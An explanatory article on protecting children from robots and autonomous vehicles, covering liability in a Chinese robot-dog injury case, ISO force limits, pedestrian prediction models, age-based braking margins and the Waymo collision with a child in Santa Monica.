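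### Who is responsible?

The Chaozhou family sued the restaurant for a little over 10,000 yuan, arguing that it had no safety signs and too little protection around the robot. The restaurant replied that its staff had repeatedly asked the mother to watch her child and had gone with the family to hospital. It said it had also paid part of the medical bill and not charged for the meal.

The court found that the restaurant had not proved it met its duty to keep customers safe. It also found the guardian at fault for poor supervision, and ordered the restaurant to bear 50% of the loss. Even if the court accepted the whole claim, the restaurant's share would be not much more than 5,000 yuan, which is unlikely to make a restaurant redesign anything.

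The ruling divided the loss between the operator and the parent. The robot's manufacturer doesn't appear in People's Daily's account of the case, although China's Civil Code could make it liable as well. The code splits the duties roughly as follows:

- **The maker and the seller** answer for injuries that a defect in the product causes.
- **The operator**, such as a mall or restaurant, has to take reasonable care of the people on its premises.
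- **A third party** who causes the harm is liable first, and an operator that neglected its own duty then bears a supplementary share.
- **The parents** can lose part of the compensation if they failed to supervise the injured child.

In Wuhan, the third party would be the child with the remote control, or in practice that child's parents. The family could also argue that the robot dog was defective if it should have stopped by itself.

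China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on AI disputes on 7 September 2026. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the opinion creates no new law and guides judges in applying the existing codes. Under the opinion, an AI system can't be liable, so responsibility always falls on a person or a company.

The Supreme People's Court's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026) makes fault the default basis for liability, so an injured person generally has to show that someone was careless. Under Article 3, judges should weigh the setting, the system's degree of autonomy, its potential risks, what the developer or provider did to prevent harm, what was technically possible, and how far the user could foresee and control the damage. In a restaurant full of small children, an operator can foresee much of the possible harm.

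Physical products are an exception. Article 9 makes manufacturers and sellers liable when a defective AI product causes damage. *规则转译* (2026), a legal scholar's commentary in Legal Daily, says courts should judge defects by the product's nature and purpose, its capacity to learn, and how much control the user had. Under the last test, a company can more easily blame the user of a remote-controlled robot dog than the user of a delivery robot that chooses its own route.

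The judges who reviewed the draft wanted developers and providers to carry more responsibility for safety, according to People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026). The practical obstacle is evidence, because a bystander can film a robot hitting a child, but the company holds the logs that might explain why. Article 17 lets people ask the court to collect evidence they can't obtain themselves. If a company refuses without good reason to hand over its data, the court can presume the other side's claim is true, as Legal Daily explains.

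This should help in serious cases, but it will help less in small ones, because a family claiming 10,000 yuan has little reason to pay an expert to interpret a robot's logs when it can point to a missing sign. Operators will therefore probably learn more about signs from rulings on minor injuries than engineers will learn about detection.

The judge in the Chaozhou case advised operators to give clear warnings, plan robot routes sensibly, carry out regular inspections, train staff and have them point out the robot's route to customers. Changing the route is likely to protect a running three-year-old better than a sign the child can't read. Zhang Li, a law professor quoted by People's Daily, goes further and wants entry requirements, safety assessments and accident reporting for humanoid robots in public places. Accident reports would also begin to provide the missing data on injury rates.

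### What the safety standards limit

A court deciding whether a robot was defective will want a standard to compare it with. The most detailed limits on contact between robots and people were written for factories. ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization, covers industrial robots. A 2016 supplement, ISO/TS 15066, added limits for robots that share a workspace with people, and the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 includes much of that material.

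One of its methods is to keep the robot far enough away that it can stop before anyone reaches it. The distance has to cover how far the person and the robot each move while the robot reacts and brakes, plus an allowance for sensor error. If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, designers assume 1.6 metres per second, a brisk adult walk.

If a robot takes half a second to detect someone and stop, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.8 metres in that time, while a child running at 3 m/s covers 1.5 metres. A safety distance calculated for the walker is therefore 0.7 metres too short for the child. Even after the robot stops, the child can run into it at full speed, which is one reason for padding corners at the height of a child's head.

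The other method allows contact but limits force and pressure. The pressure limits come from a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed a probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adult volunteers until they began to feel pain. The force limits come mainly from earlier literature. For sustained contact, as when a robot traps someone, the limit is 140 newtons on the chest and 130 on the skull or forehead. For a brief knock, the chest limit doubles to 280 newtons. There is no higher limit for brief knocks to the head, and designers are supposed to prevent contact with it wherever they reasonably can.

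None of the Mainz volunteers was a child, so meeting the limits doesn't show that a robot is safe for a child. Leaving children out was reasonable for a workplace standard, since they don't work on assembly lines and few ethics committees would approve a study that presses on young children until it hurts. ISO 10218 also excludes service robots in places open to the public.

ISO 13482 is more relevant to the malls and restaurants where children meet robots, because its 2014 edition covers personal care robots, including mobile servants that fetch and carry. It requires a risk assessment that accounts for people's differing physical condition and unexpected movements, and it describes safety functions such as limiting speed and stopping when someone comes too close. It has no equivalent of the industrial table of force limits, for either children or adults. Manufacturers have to find and justify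 their own limits, and the adult factory limits are the obvious ones to borrow.

People's Daily reports that China also has national standards in force for general robot safety and for household service robots. In August 2026, China's industry ministry published a draft guide to a system of standards for humanoids.

### The same arm, an adult's chest and a child's head

A designer who uses numbers meant for adults can misjudge the risk to children. For example, if a restaurant robot's arm sweeps past a table 90 centimetres above the floor, it is at about the height of a seated adult's lower chest and a standing three-year-old's forehead.

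The industrial method treats the body part as a mass on a spring. If *m* is the moving mass of the arm and *M* the mass of the body part, the two behave in a collision like a single mass

*μ = m × M / (m + M)*

With impact speed *v* and body stiffness *k*, the energy of the collision, *½μv²*, goes into compressing the spring, which stores *F² / 2k*. Setting the two equal gives the peak force:

*F = v × √(μ × k)*

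In this example, the arm has a moving mass of 5 kg and a speed of 0.6 m/s. The adult figures below come from the industrial standard. The child's head mass is that of a typical crash-test dummy for a three-year-old, and the stiffness of the child's skull is assumed to be the same as an adult's.

| | Adult's chest | Three-year-old's head |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mass of body part | 40 kg | 2.7 kg |
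| Stiffness | 25 N/mm | 150 N/mm |
| Combined mass *μ* | 4.4 kg | 1.75 kg |
| Peak force | 200 N | about 310 N |
| Adult limit | 280 N, brief contact | 130 N, sustained contact |

The arm is well within the standard's limits for the adult. At the same speed, it hits the child's head with more than twice the sustained force that the standard allows on an adult's head. It would have to slow to about 0.25 m/s to keep the force below 130 newtons.

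A young child's skull is probably softer than an adult's, which would reduce the force. But at half the stiffness, the peak force is still about 220 newtons. The child's tolerance is presumably lower too, though nobody has measured it in this way.

Measuring only force can also make a child seem safer than an adult. The same arm would hit an adult's 4.4 kg head with more force, about 355 newtons, because a heavier head gives way less easily. The child's lighter head feels less force but accelerates about 40% more, and rapid acceleration is one way a blow injures the brain. A limit for children would therefore need to cover acceleration as well as force.

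The formula can also give a rough estimate of the force of the kick in Xinjiang. Lim gives the G1's kicking force as about 100 newtons, but this looks like a confusion with the torque of its joints, which Prada gives as over 100 newton metres. The force of a kick depends mostly on how fast the leg is moving. If 2 kg of foot and shin hit at 3 m/s, which is only a guess, the peak force on an adult's abdomen would be about 410 newtons, nearly twice the industrial limit for brief contact there.

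### Falls, and robots that fall

These limits cover the moment of contact, but both the Chaozhou child and the toddler in California also fell. A robot can push a small child gently enough to pass a force test and still make the child fall and hit their head on a tiled floor.

In *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children* (2022), Diego Paez-Granados and Aude Billard drove a service robot into adult and child crash-test dummies at 3.1 m/s (about 11 km/h). They estimated the child's risk of serious injury at 14% for the head, 20% for the neck and 50% for the chest. The adult's main risk from the robot itself was a broken shin, at 33%. Both the adult and the child also risked severe head injury from hitting the ground.

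They also found that the risk of injury from the impact fell below 5% if the robot hit at less than 1.5 m/s or had enough soft material on it. Dummies are an imperfect substitute for children, and a patrol robot at walking pace is usually slower than 3.1 m/s. Still, this is much better evidence about children than adults' pain thresholds, and it gives designers a speed to start from.

Humanoids and robot dogs pose an additional problem because they have to keep their balance. A factory emergency stop usually cuts power to the motors, which is safe for an arm bolted to the floor but makes a humanoid fall over. The G1 humanoid weighs about 70 pounds (32 kg), around twice as much as a four-year-old, so stopping it this way while children are crowded around it could injure one of them.

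ISO 25785-1, a standard in preparation, deals with robots that need active control to stay upright. It will apply to industrial robots, so even when finished it won't directly cover a robot martial arts show with children in the front row.

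## How should a machine predict someone as changeable as a child?

A seven-year-old girl is standing one metre from the kerb, facing the road. A self-driving car is approaching in the nearer lane at 30 km/h, and its near side will pass one metre out from the kerb. If she runs at 3 m/s, she will reach the kerb in a third of a second and the car's path in two-thirds. The car's sensors have a clear view of her, so the problem is to predict what she will do next.

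A car travelling at 30 km/h needs about 5 metres of hard braking to stop on a dry road. If the brakes come on 0.2 seconds after a child starts running, the car travels about 6.6 metres before stopping. If they come on after 0.6 seconds, it travels about 10 metres. A car 8 metres away would stop before reaching the child in the first case, but in the second it could hit her at almost 20 km/h.

Engineers have four main ways to model a visible person, and these lead to quite different predictions of where the girl will be in two seconds.

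| Model | Prediction for the girl | What the designer has to supply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant velocity | Exactly where she is now | Nothing beyond her current position and speed |
| Learned trajectory model | Probably close to where she is now | Recordings of other pedestrians |
| Noisily rational person | Probably still waiting, with some chance of running | Her possible goals and actions |
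| Reachable set | Anywhere within 6 metres | Her top speed |

### Constant velocity

The simplest model assumes everyone keeps moving at their current speed and in their current direction. The girl is standing still, so the model predicts she will stay where she is, which gives the car no reason to slow down.

*What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2019) showed that the constant velocity model could outperform even the best neural networks of the time. The networks had learned the layout of the places in their training data, which made their predictions less accurate in new places. A pedestrian's earlier movements were also irrelevant to the prediction.

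Neural networks have improved since then. According to *TrajEvo* (2025), the best ones now have lower average errors than simple rules on ETH-UCY, a standard set of pedestrian recordings. But this advantage may not carry over to a real car. In *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving*, Zabolotnii, Muhammad and Muhammad (2024) replayed more than four hours of sensor data from a car in Tartu, Estonia, and had four learned models predict the next 4.8 seconds. When each model gave a single path, all four had larger average errors (1.75 to 2.59 metres) than constant velocity (1.61 metres).

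The best model's error fell to 0.92 metres when it made ten guesses per pedestrian. But that score counts only the guess closest to what the pedestrian did, and a car can't identify that guess in advance. The four models had also trained on recordings from other places, so the Tartu test partly measured how well they work in an unfamiliar city.

The constant-velocity model also recovers quickly from a wrong prediction. As soon as the sensors measure the girl running at 3 m/s, the model predicts that she will keep running, but it can't predict beforehand that she will start.

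### Learning from recordings

A learned trajectory model takes a person's recent positions, sometimes with a map or the positions of nearby vehicles, and predicts a path based on how people moved in its training data. Avineri, Gil and Aperstein (2026), in *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections*, trained one on recordings from a junction near a public park in Aachen, Germany. It used 1.6 seconds of movement to predict the next 2.4 seconds, with an average error of 0.184 metres. Its inputs included how soon the pedestrian and a vehicle would collide if neither changed course, and whether the pedestrian was in a crossing area.

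Avineri and colleagues warn that an average like this can hide rare, large errors, which matter most for safety. Suppose that 95 out of 100 children at the girl's kerb stay put and five run out at 3 m/s. Over 2.4 seconds, a model that predicts that every child will stay put has an average error of 3.6 metres for each runner and zero for the others. Its overall average error is 0.18 metres, about the same as the Aachen model's, although it missed all five runners.

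Avineri and colleagues therefore also counted errors of more than a metre, and trained a network with an extra penalty for large errors. For a network that used only positions, the penalty cut the number of predictions with an average error above a metre by about 35%, and the number whose final position was more than a metre off by about 20%. But the penalty can only help with behaviour that is in the recordings, so if hardly any of the recorded children run into the road, the network still has little to learn from.

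Learned models also tend to do worse in unusual situations. *SIREN-Bench* (2026) tested them on traffic around emergency vehicles, where assuming constant velocity gave an average error of 1.44 metres and the best learned model gave 1.88 metres. The test was hard for the learned models because they had trained on ordinary motorway and city driving. *STEP* (Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that leading models were prone to errors on data unlike their training data. A child's dash into the road is unfamiliar to a model in much the same way, though neither result is about children.

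A model that can give only one path may also average two possible ones. If it learns by minimising squared error, it will predict that the girl drifts 36 centimetres towards the kerb in 2.4 seconds, an average that matches no actual child's movement. Several paths, each with a probability, would describe her better. But the planner then has to decide how to respond to a 5% chance that she runs, and Zabolotnii and colleagues point out that unlikely paths can make a car react to people who are only walking along the pavement.

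### A person with a goal

A third approach starts from what the person wants. The designer gives each possible action a value, such as how directly it takes the person to her goal. The model then assumes that people usually choose actions with high values but sometimes don't:

*P(action) is proportional to exp(β × value)*

The number β (beta) sets how strongly the value matters. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and at a very high β the person nearly always takes the best one. If waiting is worth 1 more than running, the probability that the girl runs is

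*P(run) = 1 / (1 + exp(β))*

This is 4.7% at β = 3 and 38% at β = 0.5.

In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) treat β as a measure of how well the model fits the person's behaviour, whereas researchers traditionally treat it as a measure of how rational the person is. Somebody who walks round a coffee spill is behaving sensibly, but looks irrational to a robot that doesn't know about the spill. Similarly, a girl who chases a ball into the road may be doing what makes sense to her, and the model predicts her movements badly because it doesn't include the ball.

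Fisac and colleagues let the robot adjust β as it watches the person. The robot gives each candidate value of β a weight. After each action the person takes, it multiplies each weight by the probability it had predicted for that action using that β, then rescales the weights to add up to 100%.

For example, the car at the kerb might consider only two values, β = 3 and β = 0.5, weighting them equally at first and updating the weights with a new observation every 0.2 seconds. The girl stands still for five observations, which raises the weight on β = 3 to about 90%, and then she runs.

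| Time since she started | Distance she has run | Weight on β = 3 | Weight on β = 0.5 | Predicted chance of running in the next step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 s | 0 m | 90% | 10% | 8% |
| 0.2 s | 0.6 m | 53% | 47% | 20% |
| 0.4 s | 1.2 m | 12% | 88% | 34% |

The software's confidence in its model drops within two steps, but by then she is already in the road. The second she spent standing still also made the prediction worse, lowering the predicted chance of running from 21%, with equal weights, to 8%. Fisac and colleagues limit this effect by shifting the weights back towards equality between observations, so that older evidence counts for less.

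Lowering β also isn't enough to make the software predict that she will keep running. With two possible actions, the predicted chance of running is only 50% even at β = 0. To predict a higher chance, the software must also revise its estimate of her goal, which the method allows if her real goal is on its list. After the first step, simply assuming that she will continue at a constant velocity would serve the car better than only lowering β.

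Fisac and colleagues tested the method on 48 recorded walks by 16 people, replaying each one while a simulated drone flew across the same room. When people walked round a spill the drone had no information about, adjusting β kept the drone further from them and got it to its destination sooner than a fixed high or low β did. When people headed for a goal that wasn't on the list, the drone kept a similar distance either way but arrived several seconds sooner when β was adjusted.

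These were gentle conditions, with the drone flying at no more than 0.25 m/s and its model assuming that people either walked at about 1 m/s or stood still. The model didn't include running as an action, so it gave running zero probability whatever the value of β. It could update its estimate of walking speed, but again only after the person had moved.

The drone's planner rejected any route with more than a 1% chance of a collision. Even at β = 3, a car with the same limit would have to slow down for the girl, but also for every adult standing at the kerb. Raising β to 6 cuts the chance of running to 0.25%, so the car no longer has to slow down for the adults, but it doesn't slow down for the girl either. Until she moves, the car can't tell her from a patient adult by motion alone, so any extra caution has to be based on something else it can observe, such as her height or the school behind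 her.

### Everywhere she could be

The fourth approach makes no guess about what the girl wants. The reachable set contains every place she could get to in the time available:

*distance ≤ top speed × time*

A child who runs at 3 m/s could be anywhere within 3 metres of her starting point after one second, 6 metres after two and 9 metres after three. The area she could be in grows with the square of the time, from about 28 square metres after one second to about 254 after three.

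A planner that keeps out of the whole set is safe even if the girl sets off without warning, as long as it assumes the right top speed. For many seven-year-olds, 3 m/s is too low. If she can sprint at 4 m/s, the two-second circle has a radius of 8 metres instead of 6.

The price is speed. Suppose the car has to be stationary by the time she could first reach its path. It takes 0.2 seconds for the brakes to come on, and after that the car loses 7 m/s of speed every second. The highest speed at which it can pass depends on how far she is from its path:

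| Distance from the car's path | Time she needs to reach it | Highest speed for the car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 m | 2 s | 45 km/h |
| 2 m | 0.67 s | 12 km/h |
| 1 m | 0.33 s | 3 km/h |
| 0.6 m | 0.2 s | 0 km/h |

The girl is 2 metres from the car's path, so the car can pass her at 12 km/h. If she were standing at the kerb, it would have to go slower than most people walk, and if she were 60 centimetres from its path, it would have to stop. Adults can run faster than 3 m/s, so the rule would slow the car even more around them, and on a busy shopping street it would hardly move.

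One way to shrink the set is to rule out some of the things a person could do. In *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes*, Söderlund, Jiang and colleagues (2023) describe a pedestrian on a zebra crossing whose conventional reachable set is so large that the cars on both sides have to stop. They sort recorded walks by type of behaviour and keep only those that match the pedestrian's current behaviour, position and rough heading. They then use the speeds in those recordings to compute a smaller set.

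The smaller set is guaranteed to contain the pedestrian only if the software has classified the behaviour correctly and the past data include the extremes of that behaviour. Both conditions are doubtful for the girl. The software would probably classify her as waiting, and recordings of people who waited contain no sprint into the road.

Another way to shrink the set of possible moves is to assume that people obey traffic law. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) calculates where another car could go, then removes the moves that would break the rules, such as overtaking where a sign forbids it. This is fairly reasonable for licensed drivers, but for a child it would remove the move that the car most needs to be ready for.

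A designer who finds 12 km/h too slow has to accept some risk, and can use one of the other three models to estimate how much. Slowing from 30 km/h to 20 km/h still helps, because it halves the car's stopping distance to about 3.3 metres.

### When every path looks unsafe

The same problem is worse for a robot in a crowd. If five children are standing within 2 metres of a mall robot, each could run to any spot in front of it in about a second. A planner that avoids every place a child could reach will find no safe path forward.

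Trautman and Krause (2010) named the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. When the surroundings are complicated enough, a robot's planner rejects every forward path, and the robot stops or makes pointless manoeuvres, usually even though a usable path exists.

Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that predicting each person more accurately isn't enough. If a group is walking towards a robot shoulder to shoulder, the robot will find no gap even if it knows exactly where everyone will walk, because a gap appears only when people see the robot and move apart. Trautman instead predicted the movements of the people and the robot jointly, assuming that each makes some room for the other.

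He tested this in 488 runs in a university dining hall, at densities of up to about one person per square metre. A planner that predicted people without this cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative one. Trying to keep out of everybody's way wasn't safe either, since in one run the robot hit a wall while doing so.

Freezing can also be partial. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) argues that the problem includes a car creeping across a junction, and cites a threefold loss of performance at crowd densities well below those at which robots stop completely. *Frozone* (2020) tries to avoid freezing without people's help, by predicting where pedestrians are likely to box the robot in and steering away early. It aims only to make freezing rarer in moderately dense crowds, because in denser ones a robot can hardly avoid it unless people cooperate.

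A robot can't rely on children to cooperate by making room for it. Adults in a dining hall want to get to their tables and can easily let the robot past, but the children who blocked Robovie in Osaka wanted it to stop. A robot that assumes such children will step aside will keep driving towards them, but if it assumes no cooperation, it will freeze, as the children want. A planner can assume cooperation when choosing a route, but it should still be able to stop the robot before contact if a child doesn't move.

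### A larger margin for children

If motion can't distinguish the girl from an adult, the car could try to recognise that she is a child. VLM-VPI, which Pu and colleagues published in April 2026, does this with two AI models. They run once the car is at a junction and less than 15 metres from a pedestrian:

1. A vision-language model, which takes images and produces text, describes a single frame from the front camera, including the pedestrian's posture, direction of gaze and apparent age.
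2. A language model receives that description, a log of how the car and the pedestrian have moved, and six worked examples from real streets in Toronto. The examples are a child, an adult and a senior who gave way to the car, and one of each who didn't.
3. The language model classifies the pedestrian as yielding or non-yielding and as a child, an adult or a senior, and gives its reasons.
4. If the answer is "yielding", the car drives on under its normal autopilot. If it is "non-yielding", a simple program brakes, and brakes harder the closer the pedestrian is.

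The basic distance for an adult is 9.35 metres, based on emergency braking tests in 2025 cars. Pu and colleagues multiply it by 1.4 for children and 1.2 for seniors, and scale the other distances the same way.

| Braking | Child | Adult | Senior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mild (0.2 g) | 19.6–26.2 m | 14.0–18.7 m | 16.8–22.4 m |
| Moderate (0.4 g) | 13.1–19.6 m | 9.4–14.0 m | 11.2–16.8 m |
| Heavy (0.7 g) | 6.6–13.1 m | 4.7–9.4 m | 5.6–11.2 m |
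| Emergency (1.0 g) | under 6.6 m | under 4.7 m | under 5.6 m |

The mild setting for children can almost never apply, because the car doesn't run the models until it is within 15 metres of the child. If the child doesn't yield, the car will almost always have to brake moderately or harder, and it has less time for moderate braking than the table suggests. Pu and colleagues don't report how long the two models take to respond. If they took one second, a car travelling at 30 km/h would by then be less than 7 metres from the child, which is almost in the emergency range.

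In simulation, VLM-VPI identified the pedestrian's intent correctly in 92.3% of 112 scenarios, compared with 78.4% for a simple rule based on distance and speed, and 88.4% for the same models without the six examples. (The breakdown by difficulty adds up to 104 correct, or 92.9%.) It was right in 10 of the 14 most ambiguous scenarios, which included false starts and changes of direction and are probably the closest to how children behave at a kerb.

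Pu and colleagues tested the age margins in 60 scenarios for each age group, including 40 in which the pedestrian didn't yield. They counted a conflict whenever a collision was less than two seconds away at the current closing speed.

| | Simple rule | Same margins for everyone | Margins by age |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conflicts with children | 18 of 60 | 10 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| Conflicts with adults | 9 of 60 | 2 of 60 | 2 of 60 |
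| Conflicts with seniors | 15 of 60 | 11 of 60 | 5 of 60 |
| Non-yielding children missed | 10 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 3 of 40 |

The reported 60% reduction for children is a drop from 10 conflicts to 4. With so few events, one or two different outcomes would have changed the percentage considerably. Some reduction is unsurprising, since a car that brakes from further away will nearly always have more time to spare.

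The bottom row of the table matters most for the girl at the kerb. The larger margin did not help the three children whom the system wrongly classified as yielding, because the car brakes only after a "non-yielding" classification. Pu and colleagues attribute these misses to pedestrians who stood still and then suddenly began to cross, in less than 0.3 seconds. A child needs the extra room most in a dart-out like this.

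The system also runs the models only once per encounter. Bokkasam and Gangisetty describe pedestrians in Indian traffic who hesitate, pause or change direction even after they have started to cross. A single yes-or-no answer can't account for these changes. A safer design would also apply the child's margin to a child who seems to be waiting, by slowing down a little before she does anything.

### What a simulated child can show

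The children in these tests were simulated pedestrians under 18 in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Pu and colleagues moved them with CARLA's standard walking software, unchanged. They didn't chase balls, follow friends or misjudge the car's speed as real children do. The tests therefore show that the car leaves more room for a figure it has classified as a child, but not whether 1.4 is the right multiplier for real children's behaviour.

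Although the simulation used the same margins and walking software for everyone, children had 10 conflicts and adults had only 2. The system missed three non-yielding children and one non-yielding adult, which explains little of the gap. The scenarios may have differed in starting positions or speeds, or the gap may be partly due to chance. Real children's impulsiveness can't explain it because the simulation didn't include it.

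The conflict counts in another test are also hard to reconcile with its design. A car at 30 km/h is 1.8 seconds away from a pedestrian 15 metres directly ahead, which is already a conflict by the study's definition. Yet Pu and colleagues counted only 33 conflicts in 200 runs with starting speeds of 25 to 35 km/h.

They also tried other multipliers. For children, 1.2 gave seven conflicts, 1.4 gave four and 1.6 gave three. A larger margin is always better on this measure, so the choice of 1.4 depends on how much delay people will tolerate. They didn't try giving adults the child's margin, which would show whether the car needs to estimate anyone's age.

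The system also classified 24 real scenes from Toronto. It was right about all 8 adults, 7 of the 8 seniors and 6 of the 8 children. That fits the idea that children are harder to predict, but with groups this small, the two-person gap between adults and children could easily be luck. The system didn't control a car in those scenes, so they don't test the margins.

### Age or uncertainty?

A designer could have the car slow down for anyone whose behaviour is uncertain, instead of classifying people by age. This would also cover unpredictable adults, such as someone who is drunk or running for a bus, who would get the smallest safety margin if the car classified them as adults. This approach would be easier to build too, because the major driving datasets lack age labels.

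This approach has the same weakness that Fisac's method has at the kerb. The car can respond only once someone's behaviour looks uncertain, and a child who is about to run may be standing still. The car could treat everyone who stands near a kerb as uncertain, but then it would drive down a 200-metre shopping street at 12 km/h, which takes a minute instead of 24 seconds. Many passengers would not accept that, and other drivers might overtake in dangerous places.

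Age helps a machine predict what someone may do. In the US injury records, dart-outs made up a far larger share of pedestrian injuries among young children than among adults. A car that ignores such a large difference will drive either too fast near children or too slowly near everyone else.

But the software doesn't have to sort people into fixed classes to use it. In the invented example of the pedestrians at a kerb, 40% of children and 5% of adults stepped out without pausing. If the software estimates a 30% chance that a person is a child, the chance that this person steps out is

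*0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 5% = 15.5%*

The planner can set the car's speed from that figure. If someone's age is unclear, the car then leaves a margin between the child's and the adult's, and its speed doesn't jump when the estimate changes slightly. The car's caution is based on uncertainty, and age is one input. Other inputs can include a nearby school, a ball in the road, or an adult holding the child's hand.

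### When the estimate is wrong

Even a good age classifier will make many mistakes on a street where most people are adults. Suppose it recognises 90% of children and mislabels 5% of adults as children. Of 980 adults and 20 children, it will label 49 adults and 18 children as children, so nearly three-quarters of the people given the larger safety margin meant for children will be adults who don't need it. The other two children will get the smaller margin meant for adults.

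Mistaking each of the 49 adults for a child delays the car by a few seconds, but the two missed children lose protection. The software should therefore assume that someone is a child when it is unsure. It should start with a margin that is already safe for an adult and use the age estimate only to increase it.

Mistaking a short adult for a child is usually safe. If a passing car gives a woman who is 1.4 metres tall the extra room it would give a child, she may never notice. She would notice if a mall robot spoke to her as though she were seven, so the designer of a talking robot should not let its estimate of who is a child affect how it speaks.

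Wheelchair users are a harder case because they are about as tall as a young child when seated, but the risk is different. They are unlikely to dart out, but they may need longer to cross and can't easily get back onto a kerb, so they mainly need the car to give them time. VLM-VPI has no category for them. It also lets the car return to autopilot after it has stood still for two seconds, provided that the pedestrian is at least 5 metres away, or 7 metres for a child, even if the person is still in the road. The car can run the models again after that, but someone whose wheel is stuck in a tram track, or a child who has crouched down to pick something up, shouldn't have to depend on a second classification.

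There is also a privacy problem. To find the few children, the car has to estimate the age of everyone it passes, without their consent. VLM-VPI saves the camera image as a file and logs the full reasoning, including the age group. That is reasonable in a simulator, but a fleet of cars doing the same would build up records of where and when children are out, possibly alone.

A company could better protect privacy by having the car itself estimate whether someone is a child, using body size and not faces, and delete the estimate within seconds. But investigators need these estimates after a crash, and a family suing the company would want them too. One compromise is to keep only the estimates from the few seconds around a collision or an emergency stop.

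Height alone may be enough for much of this. The car already measures height when it detects someone, so it could give more room to anyone under about 1.4 metres without estimating their age. This rule would cover most young children, many wheelchair users and some short adults, although wheelchair users would still need the extra time. It would mainly miss tall older children, who would get the adult margin. They probably need the extra room less, since virtual cars struck 12-year-olds much less often than 6-year-olds in the Iowa experiment.

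## What should a self-driving car do about a child it cannot yet see?

A car can measure a child's height or predict where she will run only after its sensors detect her. On 23 January 2026 in Santa Monica, California, a nine-year-old girl ran out from between two stationary vehicles in front of a driverless car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. The car, which was travelling at 17 mph, braked hard but still hit her, causing minor injuries.

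### The collision in Santa Monica

The most detailed public account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents and recommends safety changes. According to the report, the car had dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school at about 8:30 in the morning, then turned left into 24th Street with nobody on board. The road was dry and the weather clear.

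Five vehicles were queuing in the oncoming lane for the stop sign by the school. The girl got out of the last one, on the side away from the Waymo. She went towards the front of that vehicle, then crossed quickly behind the one ahead, a Chevrolet Suburban (a large SUV). The Waymo hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb.

She had come from the car's left, so she was almost across when it hit her. A car arriving a fraction of a second later might have missed her completely, which is another reason a slightly lower speed could have helped.

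Santa Monica police said the girl had crossed outside the crosswalk and away from the crossing guard, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school*. A Waymo remote assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

The official accounts differ about the SUV. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) describes it as double-parked in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the notice that opened its investigation. The NTSB, which had video from the car and from a school camera, places it in the queue at the stop sign. A double-parked car outside a school is an obvious sign that a child may be getting out. A queue at a stop sign looks more ordinary, though at that hour some of the drivers were probably dropping off children.

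The speed limit where the car hit her was 25 mph, but a 15-mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. The NTSB doesn't report the car's speed in the school zone, but the car could have obeyed both limits. If it left the zone at 15 mph and started braking 5 metres before the impact, it had 7 metres to reach 17 mph, which takes only gentle acceleration. Either way, a child is about as likely to run into the road just past the end of a school zone as just inside it.

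### Fast reactions or a lower speed

Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so an impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph.

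The model driver in Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) is a demanding standard in that they are unimpaired and always have their eyes on the conflict, which no real driver manages. But the model covers only how soon that driver responds and what they do to avoid the crash, not how fast they were driving beforehand. In Waymo's comparison, the driver is already travelling at 17 mph when the girl appears.

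NHTSA is investigating the seconds before that. It opened PE26001 on 28 January to find out whether the car showed "appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time. Its notice mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The agency also plans to examine how Waymo's software is meant to behave in and around school zones, whether it keeps to speed limits, and what the car did after the impact.

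Waymo's claim and NHTSA's concern could therefore both be right, because the car may have braked sooner than any human would have and still have been going too fast for the street.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of self-driving cars, favours a different human benchmark, the careful and competent driver. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he argues that calling a crash unavoidable can be unconvincing once one considers how such a driver would have responded to the risks in the scene. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* applies this to Santa Monica, arguing that a careful driver would slow down before any child ran out, expecting that one might. Koopman also notes, in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

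The best argument for Waymo is that many real drivers are neither attentive nor careful. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, points out in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymo's cars, unlike many people, obey the speed limit in school zones. He adds that the collision would have been much more severe at a higher speed. If most drivers passed that queue at 25 mph, replacing them with Waymos would make the street safer even if the Waymos were also too fast.

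That is a good reason to allow robotaxis near schools, but not to leave their speed there unchanged. California's basic speed law also requires drivers to go slower than the posted limit when visibility or the presence of children makes that speed unsafe, according to *Child Injured by Waymo Self-Driving Car Near Grant Elementary in Santa Monica*, an article by the law firm GoSuits.

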